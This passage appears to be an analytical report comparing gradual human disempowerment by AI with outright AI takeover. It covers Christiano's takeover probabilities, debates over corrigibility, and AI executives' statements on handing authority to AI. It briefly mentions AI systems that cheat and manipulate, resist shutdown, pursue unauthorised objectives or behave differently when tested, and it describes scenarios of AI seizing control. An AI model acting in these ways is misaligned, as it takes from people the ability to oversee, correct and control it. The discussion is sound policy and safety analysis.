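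In the hammer factory, if the robots do what the owner wants, he keeps his business and the workers lose influence to him, so the problem is concentrated power. If the owner loses control too, the machines no longer seem to be doing what he wants, and the problem is misalignment. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* drew a similar conclusion, claiming that corrigibility would solve the problem. Corrigibility usually means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, though the commenter noted that researchers use the word in very different senses.

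Futerman's work on shutdown highlights a case that neither argument covers. An owner's machines may obey every order, but competition may leave him only one viable order. If he slows the factory down to keep his staff, a competitor takes his customers. When all the owners are in this position, none of them directs the industry, although no machine has disobeyed and no single owner has gained control. This meets the first two of the critic's conditions. The preprint gave no probability, so it is unclear whether the case meets the third.

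One co-author conceded, in reply to a detailed comment on the paper's LessWrong announcement, that they had not worked out how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover. He was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thought it made a takeover more likely. His view is reasonable, because a hostile system would have much less to seize in a society that had already handed its factories, police and ministries to AI systems.

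Duvenaud defended the idea as "a second alignment problem". He imagined a government using a slightly superhuman AGI internally. Some people want the AGI's constitution to favour world peace and others want it to put domestic interests first, so it gets a muddled mixture. Factions then compete to edit the constitution until the system serves the growth of a particular power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised. A sceptic could call this concentrated power, though the label affects the remedy. Guarding against plotters might prevent this outcome if a few people had planned it, but in Duvenaud's example it results from factions squabbling.

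### Joining in

Some alignment researchers applied ideas from their own field to gradual disempowerment. In a workshop proposal, Steinhardt suggested publishing many examples of AI acting on good values for later models to learn from. This would not require any institution to change, but it assumes that what people write about AI shapes the character of later systems. The retraining experiment Douglas suggested under his list of projects would be a cheap first test of that assumption.

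Paul Christiano is the most prominent case, because he helped define the alignment problem and had written about slow loss of control years before the preprint. The organisers of the Berkeley workshop in May 2026 announced a talk by him called "A typical, reasonably-good future". Six months later, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he opened with the point he considered most important, that there is a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years.

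He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He said that no model could supply a probability, but he felt the odds would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, and he hoped the real figure was much lower. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had estimated in September that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control was 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, which implies an annual risk of about 6 per cent in the second and third years.

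The two subjects are compatible, since a talk about a reasonably good future is about the case where people avoid a takeover, and the lectures are about how to avoid one. Christiano shares the underlying concern, and told his audience that a takeover would end human self-determination even if everybody survived. By his definition, a society could gradually reach much the same outcome, provided that the AI systems running it were pursuing their own goals.

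Infobae reports that Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety test as evidence for urgency. The test consists of tasks that would take a freelancer about ten hours. AI systems completed about 40 per cent of them acceptably by November, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier. Christiano used this to show how fast AI is improving, but it is also a rough measure of how much paid work people could lose, which bears on gradual disempowerment. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he says that four years of progress like that seen since 2018 could produce billions of AI systems better than the best humans at everything, in which case disempowerment would hardly be gradual.

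### Alignment easy, alignment hard

After the San Diego workshop in December 2025, Douglas described a tension between a group that thought alignment was easy and wanted to solve the remaining problems, and a group that thought alignment was hard and hoped the problem of life after AGI would persuade people to halt AGI altogether. He called the two groups strange bedfellows and considered the tension one of the more productive ones.

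People who expect alignment to succeed and people who want a halt to AI development could share a workshop because both were interested in whether a stable, good society after AGI is possible, but they wanted different answers. The first group needs a design for that society and has to work on any gaps in it. The second group can use those gaps to argue for a halt. Duvenaud's complaint that nobody had a plan would disappoint the first group and support the second group's case.

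People who think alignment is very hard already have a reason to stop building AGI, so the gradual disempowerment argument is useful to them mainly for persuading others. It gives people who trust engineers to solve alignment a separate reason to worry. If aligned AI would still leave people powerless and nobody can design a society that prevents it, then believing that alignment is easy no longer settles whether to build AGI. Douglas's list of projects had left room for this conclusion.

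Krueger's announced talk in Berkeley on how a pause would work suggests that the organisers took the second group seriously. Each group would find it hard to test the other's view, because the evidence about how hard alignment is will come mostly from systems more capable than today's.

### What executives said about a handover

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether society should hand decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions, and reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains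 Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei's earlier statements lend some support to both accounts. He had said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026), he denied on 25 November that Anthropic favours handing political authority to AI. He distinguished political authority from bounded work that AI could do independently, such as driving, designing cancer drugs or writing software. He said that public decisions don't become legitimate just because a machine makes them more safely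 or efficiently.

This distinction would rule out government by AI, but it doesn't answer the preprint's argument about the state. A country could follow the distinction exactly, with AI doing all the bounded work and elected people making every law, and still end up with a government that no longer depended on its citizens' labour or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argued that most of people's influence comes from that dependence.

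Other executives' statements leave a similar gap. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on 18 November that people should not willingly hand AI the decisions about humanity's direction. Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". His reason, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, was that people could hardly keep control of AI that improves itself without constraint. Altman's worry about a bad choice and Wang's about losing the ability to choose both leave out the factory owner who buys robots because his competitor did.

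Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, took a position much closer to the preprint's. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on his team's blog, published on 20 August, Ball (2026) asked how to restructure free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency. In the copy in his newsletter, *These Parchment Barriers*, he makes almost the same argument about soldiers and taxpayers as Kulveit and colleagues. Ball considers the concentration of power the largest long-run risk. He was writing in a personal capacity, so OpenAI has not adopted the view.

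In October he gave a Harvard lecture on the competitive pressure that could push companies' human managers to give up control, and he adapted it for OpenAI's site as *The Silent Consensus*. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* gives a hostile account of his remedies. According to this account, he wanted to use agreements and incentives for companies to avoid building the kinds of system that could cause this loss of control, and was willing to restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few or perhaps nationalise the industry. The reviewer objected that this would leave a handful of companies, presumably including OpenAI, with a monopoly. If the account is fair, the objection is serious for a team founded to prevent concentrated power.

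Meta proposes giving AI to everyone. In the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg says the defining question is who will have access to superintelligence. He followed this with an August essay saying he didn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. Platformer pointed out that the essay's policy proposals, including faster approval of data centres and fewer restrictions on training data, match Meta's commercial interests. Wide access would help people, but Kulveit's objection to AI representatives applies here too, because companies and states would get the same technology and could run far more of it.

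### Which statements changed a practice

Wang supported his position by noting that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and signed an industry accord on superintelligence, and that Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of to speed up self-improvement. The delay was a change of practice, though it concerned the safety of one product. The proposal on computing power would be more relevant, and Meta could let others check its own use by publishing figures. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, noticed that Wang's essay didn't say that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating a deal with China.

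At the other companies, the changes concern whether AI systems obey people more than whether people keep their influence. Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has held a nine-week public consultation and is drafting a code that would forbid its AI systems from resisting shutdown, pursuing unauthorised objectives or behaving differently when they detect a test. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. AI systems could meet all of these standards and still replace human workers.

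In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, recommends "strategic friction", meaning fixed steps at which a person has to take part. She argues that removing people from a process worsens oversight and erodes the skills they would need to take over again. Developers could build such steps into their products, but a company that did this alone would be selling a slower product than its rivals, so the idea probably needs an industry standard or a law.

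### Takeover first, or both at once?

Christiano puts takeover first because he thinks time is short. He sees a material risk within six to twelve months, thinks no available fix for models that cheat and manipulate is reliable yet, and wants developers to slow down now. Greenblatt's view also supports putting takeover first, because he would leave much of the study of gradual disempowerment to aligned AI advisers, which can exist only if alignment succeeds.

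The chance that a takeover would make work on life after AGI useless is a weaker reason to put takeover first than it seems. At Christiano's September estimate of a 15 per cent chance of takeover over three years, such work would keep 85 per cent of its expected value. At the 50 per cent he gave for development at full speed, it would keep half. The stronger reasons are that takeover may be closer and that technical researchers know better how to work on preventing it.

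Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning society may be a bigger challenge than preventing AI systems from pursuing overtly harmful goals, since the economy, culture and the state affect one another. If so, aligning society will take longer, and starting early matters more. Waiting for aligned advisers also assumes that whoever controls them will still have a reason to listen to the public, which Ball's argument about soldiers and taxpayers casts doubt on.

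For a researcher who could do either kind of work, Christiano's order of priorities seems right for the next few years, because a takeover in 2028 would make every other plan irrelevant. But most of the economists, lawyers and political scientists at the workshops can't do technical alignment work, so their work on society-level proposals takes very little away from it. Funding is harder to allocate, because funders can move money between the two.

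The two kinds of work can also conflict. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that measures against one bad outcome of AGI can make another more likely, particularly where controlling AI is at odds with distributing it. Letting only vetted organisations use the strongest models makes misuse harder, but it leaves ordinary people to deal with better-equipped companies and officials. Christiano's main recommendation, a slowdown, has less of this problem because it would give parliaments and courts, as well as engineers, more time. The problem would be greater if the slowdown worked by putting all advanced AI in the hands of a few licensed companies or a single government.
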